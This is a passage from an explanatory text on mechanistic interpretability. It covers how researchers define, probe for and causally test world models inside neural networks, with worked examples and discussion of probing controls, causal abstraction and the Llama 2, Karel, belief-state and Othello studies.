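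*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ₁(*w*)

The left side maps the room to the plan through the camera, the early layers and the read-out, while the right side maps it directly. Both must give the same position.

Nobody has to write down α or describe all of *W*. For example, the world of a network that classifies handwritten digits includes people drawing with pens, which no mathematician could describe exactly. An experimenter only needs to know that a certain person was trying to draw a 7. Few networks satisfy the equation perfectly, so Li and colleagues accept a good approximation. They point out that a network that satisfies it only approximately may be combining a world model with heuristics, in which case the world model explains only part of the network's behaviour.

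The equation covers a single moment, so it requires the network to represent the state but not the transitions. A network could satisfy it by computing the robot's position from each image separately.

### Ruling out trivial models

The equation alone is too easy to satisfy, so φ₁ and *g* must belong to classes of simple functions that the researchers choose beforehand. For example, *g* might be limited to weighted sums. Li and colleagues add further conditions to exclude cases in which finding *M* in *Z* would reveal little about the network.

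A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function reads it directly from the input. If one does, the network may only have passed the model on from its input. Suppose the input describes each word by how often it occurs near other words. After a standard linear compression, these counts already form a rough model of some facts about the world, with one direction corresponding to gender and another to the relation between countries and their capitals. A network given these counts would contain a linear model of some geography before processing them. For this reason, Li and colleagues want more evidence before calling the linear representations of places and dates in language models learned. A language model receives a sequence of words, not a table of counts, so training must at least have gathered the statistics, but it is less clear how much more it did.

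The mathematician Floris Takens proved a theorem about systems whose state consists of *n* numbers and changes by a smooth rule. Under mild conditions, any 2*n* + 1 consecutive readings of a single number from such a system contain a smoothly distorted copy of its full state. For a swinging pendulum, whose state consists of an angle and a speed, *n* is 2, so five readings are enough. If a network receives one reading at each step, finding a copy of the pendulum's full motion in its activations therefore doesn't show that the network reconstructed what it could not observe. The network could have just kept the last five readings side by side.

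A world model is *emergent* if no equally simple function can recover it from the network's output. A network trained to rate the sentiment of reviews will almost inevitably contain information about sentiment in its middle layers, because the task requires it. This information is not emergent, since the output is itself a sentiment rating. Emergence in this sense does not depend on whether the model appeared suddenly during training.

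A learned and emergent model might still be a map that no other part of the network uses. In a large layer, some weighted sum will probably match some simple fact that has no effect on the output. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model *causal* only if it predicts some aspect *A* of the output. There must be a function *k* from outputs to this aspect and a function φ₂ from the model to it such that

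*k*(*f*₂(*z*)) = φ₂(*g*(*z*))

The aspect also has to vary, because any model at all would predict a constant.

Their example comes from a network that Alec Radford and co-authors trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When the researchers fixed this neuron at 0, the network wrote text that human readers judged negative. Fixing it at 1 produced positive text. The neuron affects the tone without determining the next letter. Here *A* is the tone, and *k* is a human reader's judgement of it.

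A model is *causally complete* if it determines the whole output, so that φ₂(*g*(*z*)) = *f*₂(*z*). Researchers who found such a model could describe the network entirely as a function of *M*. Li and colleagues think this may be possible for networks trained on artificial tasks, such as addition on a clock face, but they don't expect anyone to find a complete world model in ChatGPT.

The last term, *local*, relaxes the definition. A world model is local if the equations hold only for some states of the world. In 2021, Belinda Li and co-authors found that a language model tuned on descriptions of actions in a narrow domain represented the situations that resulted. They had no evidence that these representations explained anything when the text was about something else, so their finding did not support a claim about the whole language model. Li and colleagues suspect that no one will find more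 than local models in a general-purpose system.

### A corridor lamp

A tiny invented network can illustrate these conditions. Two switches, at opposite ends of a corridor, control one lamp. The circuit is closed if exactly one switch is up, and the lamp lights if the circuit is closed and the power is on. Let *a* and *b* be 1 when the respective switch is up and 0 when it is down, and let *c* be 1 when the power is on. The network predicts whether the lamp is lit:

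*h*₁ = ReLU(*a* + *b*)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1)

*h*₃ = *c*

*y* = ReLU(*h*₁ − 2*h*₂ + *h*₃ − 1)

The function ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into 0.

| Switches (*a*, *b*) | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ | *y*, power off | *y*, power on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one up | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both up | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

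We can take *M* to be the pair (*a* XOR *b*, *c*), where *a* XOR *b* is 1 if exactly one of *a* and *b* is 1. The first number indicates whether the circuit is closed and the second whether the power is on. The read-out *g* consists of two weighted sums, *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ and *h*₃, and the table shows that the first always equals *a* XOR *b*. The hidden layer therefore contains *M*.

No weighted sum of the inputs, even with a constant added, equals *a* XOR *b*. Each switch is up once across the two cases "both down" and "both up", and once across the two cases with one switch up, so any such sum has the same total over both pairs. But *a* XOR *b* totals 0 over the first pair and 2 over the second. The model as a whole is therefore learned, although its second half, *c*, is copied from the input. It is also emergent, because the output is 0 in three of the four states of *M*, so no function, however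 complicated, can recover *M* from *y*. *M* is causally complete because *y* = ReLU(*m*₁ + *m*₂ − 1), where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two numbers in *M*.

Suppose the first switch is up, the second is down and the power is on. The activations are (1, 0, 1), and *y* is 1. An experimenter changes only *h*₁, from 1 to 0. The read-out is then (0, 1), an open circuit with the power on, and the output falls to 0. The network predicts a dark corridor, as *M* implies, but its internal state misrepresents the switches because the input still has exactly one switch up.

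Other edits are harder to interpret. With both switches up and the power on, the activations are (2, 1, 1) and the output is 0. If the experimenter sets *h*₂ to 0, the read-out gives (2, 1) and the output becomes 2. The causal equation still holds, since 2 + 1 − 1 is 2, but no position of the switches could produce this state, and a value of 2 has no meaning for a lamp. Li and colleagues recommend testing the causal equation on internal states that no input produces, but the results of such a test may have no meaning in the modelled world, as with the lamp.

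The same hidden layer also contains a second model, made up of *a* OR *b*, *a* AND *b*, and *c*, which are read out as *h*₁ − *h*₂, *h*₂ and *h*₃. This model is also learned, emergent and causally complete. The two models do not contradict each other, because whether exactly one switch is up follows from whether at least one is up and whether both are. But the definition does not determine which of the two models the network "really" has.

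### Why the read-out must be simple

The lamp network's hidden layer can be in six states, one for each combination of three switch states and two power states. A yes-or-no fact assigns yes or no to each of the six, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible facts. A weighted sum plus a constant can express only ten of them exactly, including the two that are always yes or always no. If *g* can be any function, it can express all 64, because a table that lists an answer for each of the six states is a function.

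The problem is worse in larger networks. A network could merely copy a list of Othello moves into its activations, and an unrestricted *g* could then play through the list and output the resulting board. The equation would hold perfectly, but *g*, rather than the network, would have computed the board. Li and colleagues add that someone could choose any *g* and then define *M* as its output. Such a discovery could show at most that the input contained enough information to work out *M* and that the network had preserved it.

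### Putnam's rock

Philosophers met the same difficulty when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B:

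1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because signals from its surroundings keep changing it.
2. One can therefore group the states it passes through in each minute and label the groups *s*₁ to *s*₇.
3. Let A stand for "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇", and let B stand for "*s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆".
4. Under this mapping the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton does.

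The same method works for any automaton without inputs. If running the right automaton were enough to have a mind, the rock would have one. By the same reasoning, the rock would contain a model of the moon's phases, or of any other process that such an automaton can describe.

Chalmers replies that an implementation must also behave correctly in circumstances that did not arise. If someone had warmed the rock at 12:03, it might have gone from A into some state with no label. An automaton may also have rules for states it never entered during the seven minutes, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those states.

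He then shows that this reply is inadequate. A system with a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it can meet the stricter requirement for any automaton without inputs, because it has enough combinations of clock time and dial position to label as the automaton's states. If the system also records all its inputs, it implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. For example, a device that always outputs 0 would, with a dial and a recorder attached, count as implementing an automaton that checks whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 regardless.

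Chalmers's solution is to divide the automaton's state into components. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the rules prescribe. To meet these conditions, a false implementation would have to copy the entire previous state into every component at every step. With three components, it would triple in size at each step and after 100 steps would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers admits that his account would still count such a system as an implementation, though none could exist, and he leaves how to exclude it as an open problem.

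In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open system implements an automaton's trace, meaning the sequence of states the automaton goes through on one run. A trace is not enough for a world model. Even if a rock's states matched last month's phases of the moon, nobody could use the rock to find out what would happen if the moon were closer to the earth.

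Chalmers also warns against dropping the requirement that components occupy separate regions. If an arbitrary mapping of the whole system could determine each component, the components would no longer be independent and the extra structure would be lost. Interpretability researchers cannot easily keep this requirement, because trained networks tend to spread information about one thing over many neurons and to use each neuron for several things.

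### Matching a network to an algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the notion of causal abstraction to say exactly when a network implements an algorithm. They treat both as sets of variables with rules for computing some variables from others. An intervention overrides a rule, for example by holding a variable at 1. Let τ translate states of the network *L* into states of the algorithm *H*, and let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. *H* is an abstraction of *L* if, for every permitted intervention *i*,

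τ(result of running *L* under *i*) = result of running *H* under ω(*i*)

An experimenter can edit the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the edit, apply it to the algorithm and run the algorithm. Both procedures must give the same answer.

Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and apes. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. An obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. In a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, one neuron computes ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and another computes ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). Their values are equal exactly when the first two objects match, so together the neurons represent the comparison of the first pair. In an interchange intervention, an experimenter replaces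 these neurons' values with their values from a run on a different input. The network's output should then change as the algorithm's output would if she replaced the result of its first comparison in the same way.

In a network trained on the same task, researchers found no group of neurons that corresponded to a comparison. They did find the algorithm after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer, which means replacing the individual activations with certain weighted sums of them. More complicated recodings than this can produce strange results. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that makes the first comparison but never uses it, because another part computes the final answer directly from all four objects. The second comparison can be worked out from the first comparison and the final answer, so a suitable recoding matches this circuit to the algorithm with two comparisons. To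 imitate a change in the first comparison, an experimenter has to replace the function that computes the answer. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, though they recognise that the algorithm would poorly explain how the circuit solves the task.

### Every algorithm in every network

If researchers allow any recoding, Putnam's problem returns. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under certain assumptions any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task. They allow any reversible recoding of each layer, but they restrict interventions to copying in values from other runs, as researchers usually do. Their main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, and that at each layer some pattern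 of activations would produce each possible output. They also assume that there are no more possible inputs than whole numbers, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Roughly, the two main assumptions allow the recoding itself to carry out the algorithm. Because every input produces different activations, a sufficiently complicated recoding can identify the input from them and compute whatever the algorithm would have computed. After an intervention, it can convert the result back into activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm would give.

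The theorem shows only that a suitable recoding exists, and an experimenter might never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained recodings of increasing complexity and measured how often the network's output after an interchange intervention matched the algorithm's. For a small network trained on the task with two pairs of objects, non-linear recodings gave a nearly perfect match at every layer. Linear recodings worked much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones, so a researcher who used only those might have concluded that the network represented the comparisons only in its early layers. With the most complex recoding, the outputs matched more than 80 per cent of the time even for a network that still had its random starting weights.

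Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time or in reverse. The models came from the Pythia family and had between 31 million and 410 million weights, but only those with 160 million or more learned the task. Non-linear recodings still matched the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was 100 per cent for models with random weights. The theorem does not cover this result, because it applies only to networks that perform the task. A model with random weights has learned nothing about names, so the recoding must have supplied the algorithm.

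Two further results suggest how to detect such false matches. First, the match was poor when a recoding was tested on sentences with different names from those it was trained on. If the network really had a variable for the order of the names, the match should not depend on which names were used. Second, as the largest model was trained, the accuracy of linear recodings followed roughly the same course as the model's own performance, whereas an eight-layer non-linear recoding was almost perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues see this as an intuitive reason to favour linear recodings, but they cannot justify it formally, and even linear recodings sometimes did better than the model itself.

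One argument for linear recodings is that each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so it can immediately use any fact that a weighted sum recovers. But a strict linear requirement would miss some real representations. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that use the direction of an activation vector to store a symbol's identity and the vector's magnitude to store the symbol's position in the sequence. Researchers thus face the dilemma in the paper's title. If they allow only linear recodings, they may overlook structure that the network uses, and if they allow more powerful ones, they have no agreed way to decide how powerful is too powerful. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers have to decide case by case.

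### Forty-five thousand accounts of XOR

Rival explanations can also arise without complicated recodings. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for explanations in terms of logic gates such as AND and OR.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to assign every neuron a logic gate consistent with its activations. They found an average of about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in all. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that matched their steps under interchange interventions. Both algorithms matched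 perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

These numbers make the disagreement look larger than it is. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, so even two circuits that differ by a single connection count as incompatible. The perfect match with two different algorithms is more troubling because it does not depend on this way of counting. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so an experimenter has few chances to tell explanations apart.

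Networks trained on a harder task, computing several logic gates at once, had significantly fewer explanations for each gate, though the decline levelled off after four gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations based on circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody has shown whether the same is true of large language models, which Méloux and colleagues could not search in this way.

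They also ask whether it matters that an explanation is not unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may likewise be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so.

A claim about a world model depends largely on whether the rival explanations agree about what the network represents. In the lamp network, one can describe the hidden layer in terms of XOR or in terms of OR and AND. Under either description, it represents whether the circuit is closed. The choice of description would matter more for a claim about the steps the network took to reach its answer.

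### What people need to understand

The definition also requires the modelling function φ₁, which maps the world to *M*, to be simple, and this seems to bring in the explainability requirement. Li and colleagues can define simplicity mathematically when the world is mathematically precise, as with the lamp. They can't do this for most real subjects, and suggest, as one option, using functions that people can describe in terms they reasonably understand. They concede that this criterion is vague. Most people understand "socially toxic", for example, but nobody can easily write it as a formula, so researchers may have to rely on human labellers.

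This option demands less than an explanation of the network, because people have to understand what *M* stands for, such as a reviewer's mood, but not how the early layers compute it or how the later layers use it. If it were part of the definition, it would exclude models built on concepts that people could never grasp, a problem the constitutive version already has. It makes more sense as part of the test for a world model, where people use their own concepts in place of a standard they cannot write down.

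Requiring that people be able to explain a model would not exclude the trivial cases, though a supporter of the constitutive version of this requirement could defend it as a natural way to avoid the conclusion that every network contains every model. Putnam's mapping for the rock takes one sentence to explain, and the algorithm that Sutter and colleagues matched to random language models is easy to understand. Yet neither the rock nor the random models had the structure in question. The mapping for the rock fails because it would not hold in other circumstances, and the recoding of the language models failed when the names were new.

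Geiger and colleagues therefore propose judging an explanation by how well it predicts behaviour in new cases. If a child really solves the object-pair task by making two comparisons, she should also succeed when up and down arrows replace the faces she has practised on. They cite a study of language models by Jing Huang and co-authors that used only linear recodings. Internal variables found this way helped predict the models' behaviour on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a question about prices in Turkish lira, where other methods of prediction could fail.

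These results give more support to the evidential version. An experimenter may decode a variable, edit it and see the output change as predicted, yet still be wrong about the network if her recoding was powerful enough. She therefore has to say which recodings she allowed and why, and test her result on inputs she did not use to find it. Both steps improve her evidence, and neither requires a complete explanation. If she needed the only correct explanation before claiming anything about a network's internal states, she could not do so even for the XOR network of Méloux and colleagues. Where two explanations of that network predict different results for an untested input, she can run the network on that input and discard at least one of them.

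## Reading the state of the world from a network's activations

Researchers who look for a world model inside a trained network usually begin by training a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict some fact about the world from the network's activations. They are looking for the read-out *g* in the definition that Li and colleagues proposed. If they find one, the activations carry information about the state of some part of the world.

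### Training and testing a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model represents where cities are. They run the name of each city through the model and record the activations at one layer, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. They label each list with the city's true latitude and longitude. Then they set some cities aside and fit the probe to the rest, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. A linear probe predicts the label *y* from the activations *a* as *Wa* + *c*, and fitting it means choosing the numbers in *W* and *c* that make

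the sum of (*y* − *Wa* − *c*)² over all the cities, plus a penalty for large weights

as small as possible. Finally, the researchers give the probe the activations for the cities they set aside, and compare its predictions with the truth.

They need this last step because a probe can fit its training examples even if the activations carry no information about the labels. With 8,192 activations per city and only 5,000 cities, some weighted sum of the activations will almost always match the labels exactly, even if the labels are shuffled.

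Even on new examples, a probe's score is hard to interpret without a comparison. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) asks whether a score of 87.8 would be high or low. One can compare it with the score from always guessing the most common label, or with a probe's score on an untrained copy of the network, whose weights are random. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes decoded significant information from random networks. This is possible because an untrained network still passes on a scrambled version of its input.

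### When the probe does the work

If the activations preserve the input, a powerful probe can work out the answer by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model of 2018, to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. They also invented a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. "Dog" might always count as a past-tense verb, for example. No rule of grammar leads to these tags, so a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

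selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but 21.6 points more accurate at memorising random tags. This small advantage is therefore poor evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks more informative. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make the input word easier to identify.

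Other researchers have questioned what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task looks nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but the control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so the best possible probe only memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe itself. Its method, which gets the labels by prompting a language model, scored 74.48 per cent on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. By the selectivity measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the message needed to send the labels to someone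 who already has the activations. This length reflects the probe's complexity as well as its errors.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode a property. Belinkov notes that random tags suit properties of single words but that it is less clear how to extend them to other properties, so researchers have had to design controls for the particular shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning will work when researchers copy them into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe might succeed just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states from the same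 position. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Places and dates in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from Llama 2, a family of language models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They collected the names of 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. They also collected the names of historical figures with their years of death, the titles of songs, films and books with their release dates, and dated newspaper headlines. They ran each name, title or headline through a model, recorded the activations at its last token, and trained a separate linear probe for each layer.

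They scored the probes by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For the largest model, the score was 0.911 for places around the world but only 0.359 for places in New York City, most of which are obscure. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models scored higher than smaller ones. Non-linear probes with 256 hidden units did hardly any better than linear ones, reaching 0.926 on the world map and scoring lower on New York.

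Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that the geography in their map might have come from the labels used to train the probe, rather than from the model. If the model represented only which country each place is in, the probe could still produce a plausible map by learning to give every place in Peru the coordinates of central Peru, and doing the same for every other country.

To test this, they left a whole country out of the probe's training data and then asked the probe to locate places there. They measured the error as the proportion of places whose predicted positions were closer to the right spot than the prediction for the place in question. Random guessing gives 0.5. They ran similar tests on the other datasets, leaving out a state, a borough, a century, a decade or a year. These are the average errors for the largest model:

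| Dataset | Ordinary test | Whole block left out |
|---|---|---|
| World | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The probe still predicted dates well. Its error on the world map more than doubled but stayed far below chance. It tended to put a country left out of its training data in the right direction but at the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own spatial coordinates, which the probe learns to convert into latitude and longitude. They concede that the model might instead have a hierarchy of regional labels that cross national borders.

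They also found single neurons whose activity varied with place or date. When they fixed one such neuron at different values, the smallest model's prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book appeared changed. This is some evidence that the model uses the information in that neuron, though the test covered only dates and a few examples.

Marcus, in *muddles about models*, accepted the results but rejected the conclusion. He quotes a version of the abstract that claimed "literal world models"; the current version claims only "basic ingredients of a world model". His main objection is that activations that correlate with location need not represent it. The published map puts a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic, where no competent person thinks there are cities. His collaborator Ernest Davis proposed asking the model for the distance between one of those cities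 and a city that the map places correctly. If the answer does not depend on the misplaced position, the model is not using the map. Davis offered very long odds that the answer would not depend on it, but this was a prediction rather than a test result.

The misplaced cities are weaker evidence than Davis's proposed test would provide, because the probe put them in the ocean. Llama 2 may contain better information about them that a weighted sum fails to extract. If it uses that information to answer questions about distance, then it does not use Gurnee and Tegmark's map, which is Davis's point. Davis also objects that the map treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees that never joins up. On this scale, Fiji and Samoa are about 350 degrees apart, although they are neighbours in the Pacific. But Gurnee and Tegmark chose to label longitude this way, so the gap does not show how Llama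 2 represents the Pacific.

Marcus also argues that the finding is not new. Texts mention Dallas and Austin together because both are in Texas, and researchers had recovered rough geography from such patterns in 2009 and 2017 without a large language model. Li and colleagues raise a similar doubt about whether the map is learned or was already in the counts of which words occur together. Gurnee and Tegmark say that the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. A fair comparison would train the same probe on word counts for the same 39,585 places. Li and colleagues also suggest replacing the network's early layers with a random function and checking whether an equally simple probe can still recover the world model.

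### Programs that steer a robot

Training on artificial data makes it easier to separate what a network represents from what the probe works out. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a network with 350 million weights on programs in Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. The programs used five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained five starting grids, a program of six to ten commands, and the five grids that resulted from running it. The examples never showed the grid partway through a program. By the end of training, the network wrote a correct program for 92.4 per cent of new pairs of grids.

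Jin and Rinard then probed the network while it was writing programs. After each command, the probe predicted which way the robot would be facing, how far it would be from its starting position, and whether it would face an obstacle. They combined the accuracies for these three features into a single score, which was 63.2 for a linear probe, 79.1 for a probe with one hidden layer, and 82.3 for a probe with two. During the second half of training, this score and the network's success at writing programs rose closely together. We would expect this if the network relied on the robot's state, but any two things that improve during training will rise together.

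The network might only have kept a record of the starting grids and the commands so far, and the probe might be executing the program itself. Random labels could not test this because they would destroy the program's structure as well as its meaning. Jin and Rinard instead changed what the commands meant. In one version, left and right turns swapped meanings. In another, every command had the effect of a different one, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward and "move" turned it left. They ran the same programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict the new states from the original activations. If the activations held only a record, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones.

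| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse with the new meanings. The drop was smaller when only some commands were swapped, as Jin and Rinard expected, because a probe can then get the new path by reflecting the original one. They conclude that the activations hold more than a record of the commands. But the most powerful probe still scored 76.1 for meanings that the network had never encountered, so much of its 82.3 on the original task may come from the probe's own computation. Sutter and colleagues later matched an algorithm to random networks, which is another reason to give less weight to powerful non-linear read-outs.

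The test also does not rule out a shortcut. The network had read the finished grids, which show where the robot ends up under the original meanings. A probe could use a record of these grids to predict the robot's state near the end of a program, but the record would help much less with the new meanings. Part of the drop could therefore occur even if the network had merely stored everything it read.

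Jin and Rinard report that the activations also predict where the robot will be after commands that the network has not yet written. The evidence for this claim is weaker. Two commands ahead, the strongest probe scored 77.3, compared with 75.6 for a baseline that took the robot's actual current state and assumed it would not change. One command ahead, the probe scored 79.2, below that baseline's 83.9.

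### A geometry predicted in advance

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) first derived what a good predictor ought to represent and then looked for it. They generated their training data with hidden Markov models, which move at random among a few states and emit a token with each move. An observer sees only the tokens and has to infer the state.

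One of their examples emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. It has three states, *S*₀, *S*₁ and *S*ᵣ, named after the token that comes next. An observer who joins partway through has a belief state, a list of the probabilities of the three states. If *η* is the belief state and the observer sees the token *x*, the new belief state is

*η*′ = *ηT*⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of *ηT*⁽ˣ⁾)

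where *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities that the machine, starting from each state, emits *x* and moves to each other state. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

| Tokens seen | *S*₀ | *S*₁ | *S*ᵣ | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

An observer who has seen nothing and one who has seen 1, 0 make the same prediction about the next token, but once they see that token, whatever it is, only the second will know the machine's state for certain. A network that treated the two cases as the same would make worse predictions later. Shai and colleagues therefore expected networks to represent belief states, even though the training objective scores only the prediction of the next token.

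Shai and colleagues ran their main test on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief state can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and for this process the points form a fractal. They trained a transformer on the tokens and fitted a linear map from the 64 activations at its final layer to the correct belief states. The mapped points closely resembled the predicted fractal. The fractal appeared gradually over training, so the network's design alone did not produce it. It also appeared when they fitted the map to only 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the mapped points all fell at the centre of the triangle, so a linear map could not have imposed the fractal on arbitrary activations.

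In Mess3, the distances between belief states closely match the distances between the correct next-token predictions, so a network that represented only its next prediction would show much the same fractal. This world model may therefore not be emergent in Li and colleagues' sense, because an equally simple function might recover it from the network's output instead of its activations.

A second process avoids this problem. It emits two random digits and then a third that depends on whether they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Distances in the network's representation matched distances between belief states with an *R*² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The network therefore kept distinctions between belief states that did not affect its next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues could read these belief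 states only by combining the activations of all the layers, which gave the linear map more inputs.

The method also bears on the worry that probes find only what people have already thought of. The fractal would be hard to guess from the tokens, but Shai and colleagues derived it from the process that generated them. They could do this only because they had built the process themselves, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. They say that the calculation becomes intractable for larger processes, and that in board games or natural language the belief states would have too many dimensions for the network to represent them without compression. They also did not test whether the network uses its belief states to carry out the update in the formula, so their result leaves open how the network gets from one state to the next.

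### What a successful probe leaves open

A successful probe with good controls shows that the activations contain the information in an accessible form, but not that the network uses it. Belinkov attributes this gap to the method, because researchers train the probe after the network, and the probe's score doesn't take into account how the network uses its activations. He describes a study in which he and two co-authors built training data where some linguistic property had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the network's task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the trained network's activations.

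A failed probe is also hard to interpret. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer, its weights chosen by hand, that perfectly predicts the process with 36 belief states but does not represent those states linearly. A linear probe would miss them, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the network did not track the process.

Researchers have since paid more attention to whether networks use the information that probes find. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, cite a 2026 study in which Zhang decoded game states from two world models and changed their predictions by shifting activations along the directions the probes had found. Liu and Chen ran a harder test on a network that simulates two colliding objects. They edited its 192 activations once, to represent a change in one object's velocity, then let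 it run for twelve steps without further input. The simulation followed the intended new course, and the result met their standard for replication, which required success in two of three newly trained networks. When they tried to change an object's position instead, the edit failed their checks that it had changed only what they intended.

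## Changing the internal state: the Othello and chess experiments

A probe can read a board from a network's activations even if no later layer uses that board. To test whether the network uses it, researchers perform a causal intervention, changing the activations in the middle of a run and checking how the output changes. If a probe reads a black tile on some square, they adjust the activations until the probe reads a white one, leave the input as it was, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. If the network uses the board, it should then predict the moves that would be legal if the tile were white; otherwise, its predictions should stay the same.

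Almost any large disturbance will change a network's output, so the edit supports the claim about the board only if the output changes in the way the altered board implies. A successful edit also meets Harding's criterion of misrepresentation, because the network then treats the game as if it were in a position that contradicts its input.

### Othello as a list of moves

An Othello game starts with black tiles on D4 and E5 and white tiles on D5 and E4, and Black moves first. Each new tile must enclose at least one of the opponent's tiles in an unbroken straight line between it and another of the player's own tiles. The line can run along a row, column or diagonal, and every enclosed tile changes colour. Black can open with C5, D6, E3 or F4. E3, for example, encloses the white tile on E4 between E3 and E5.

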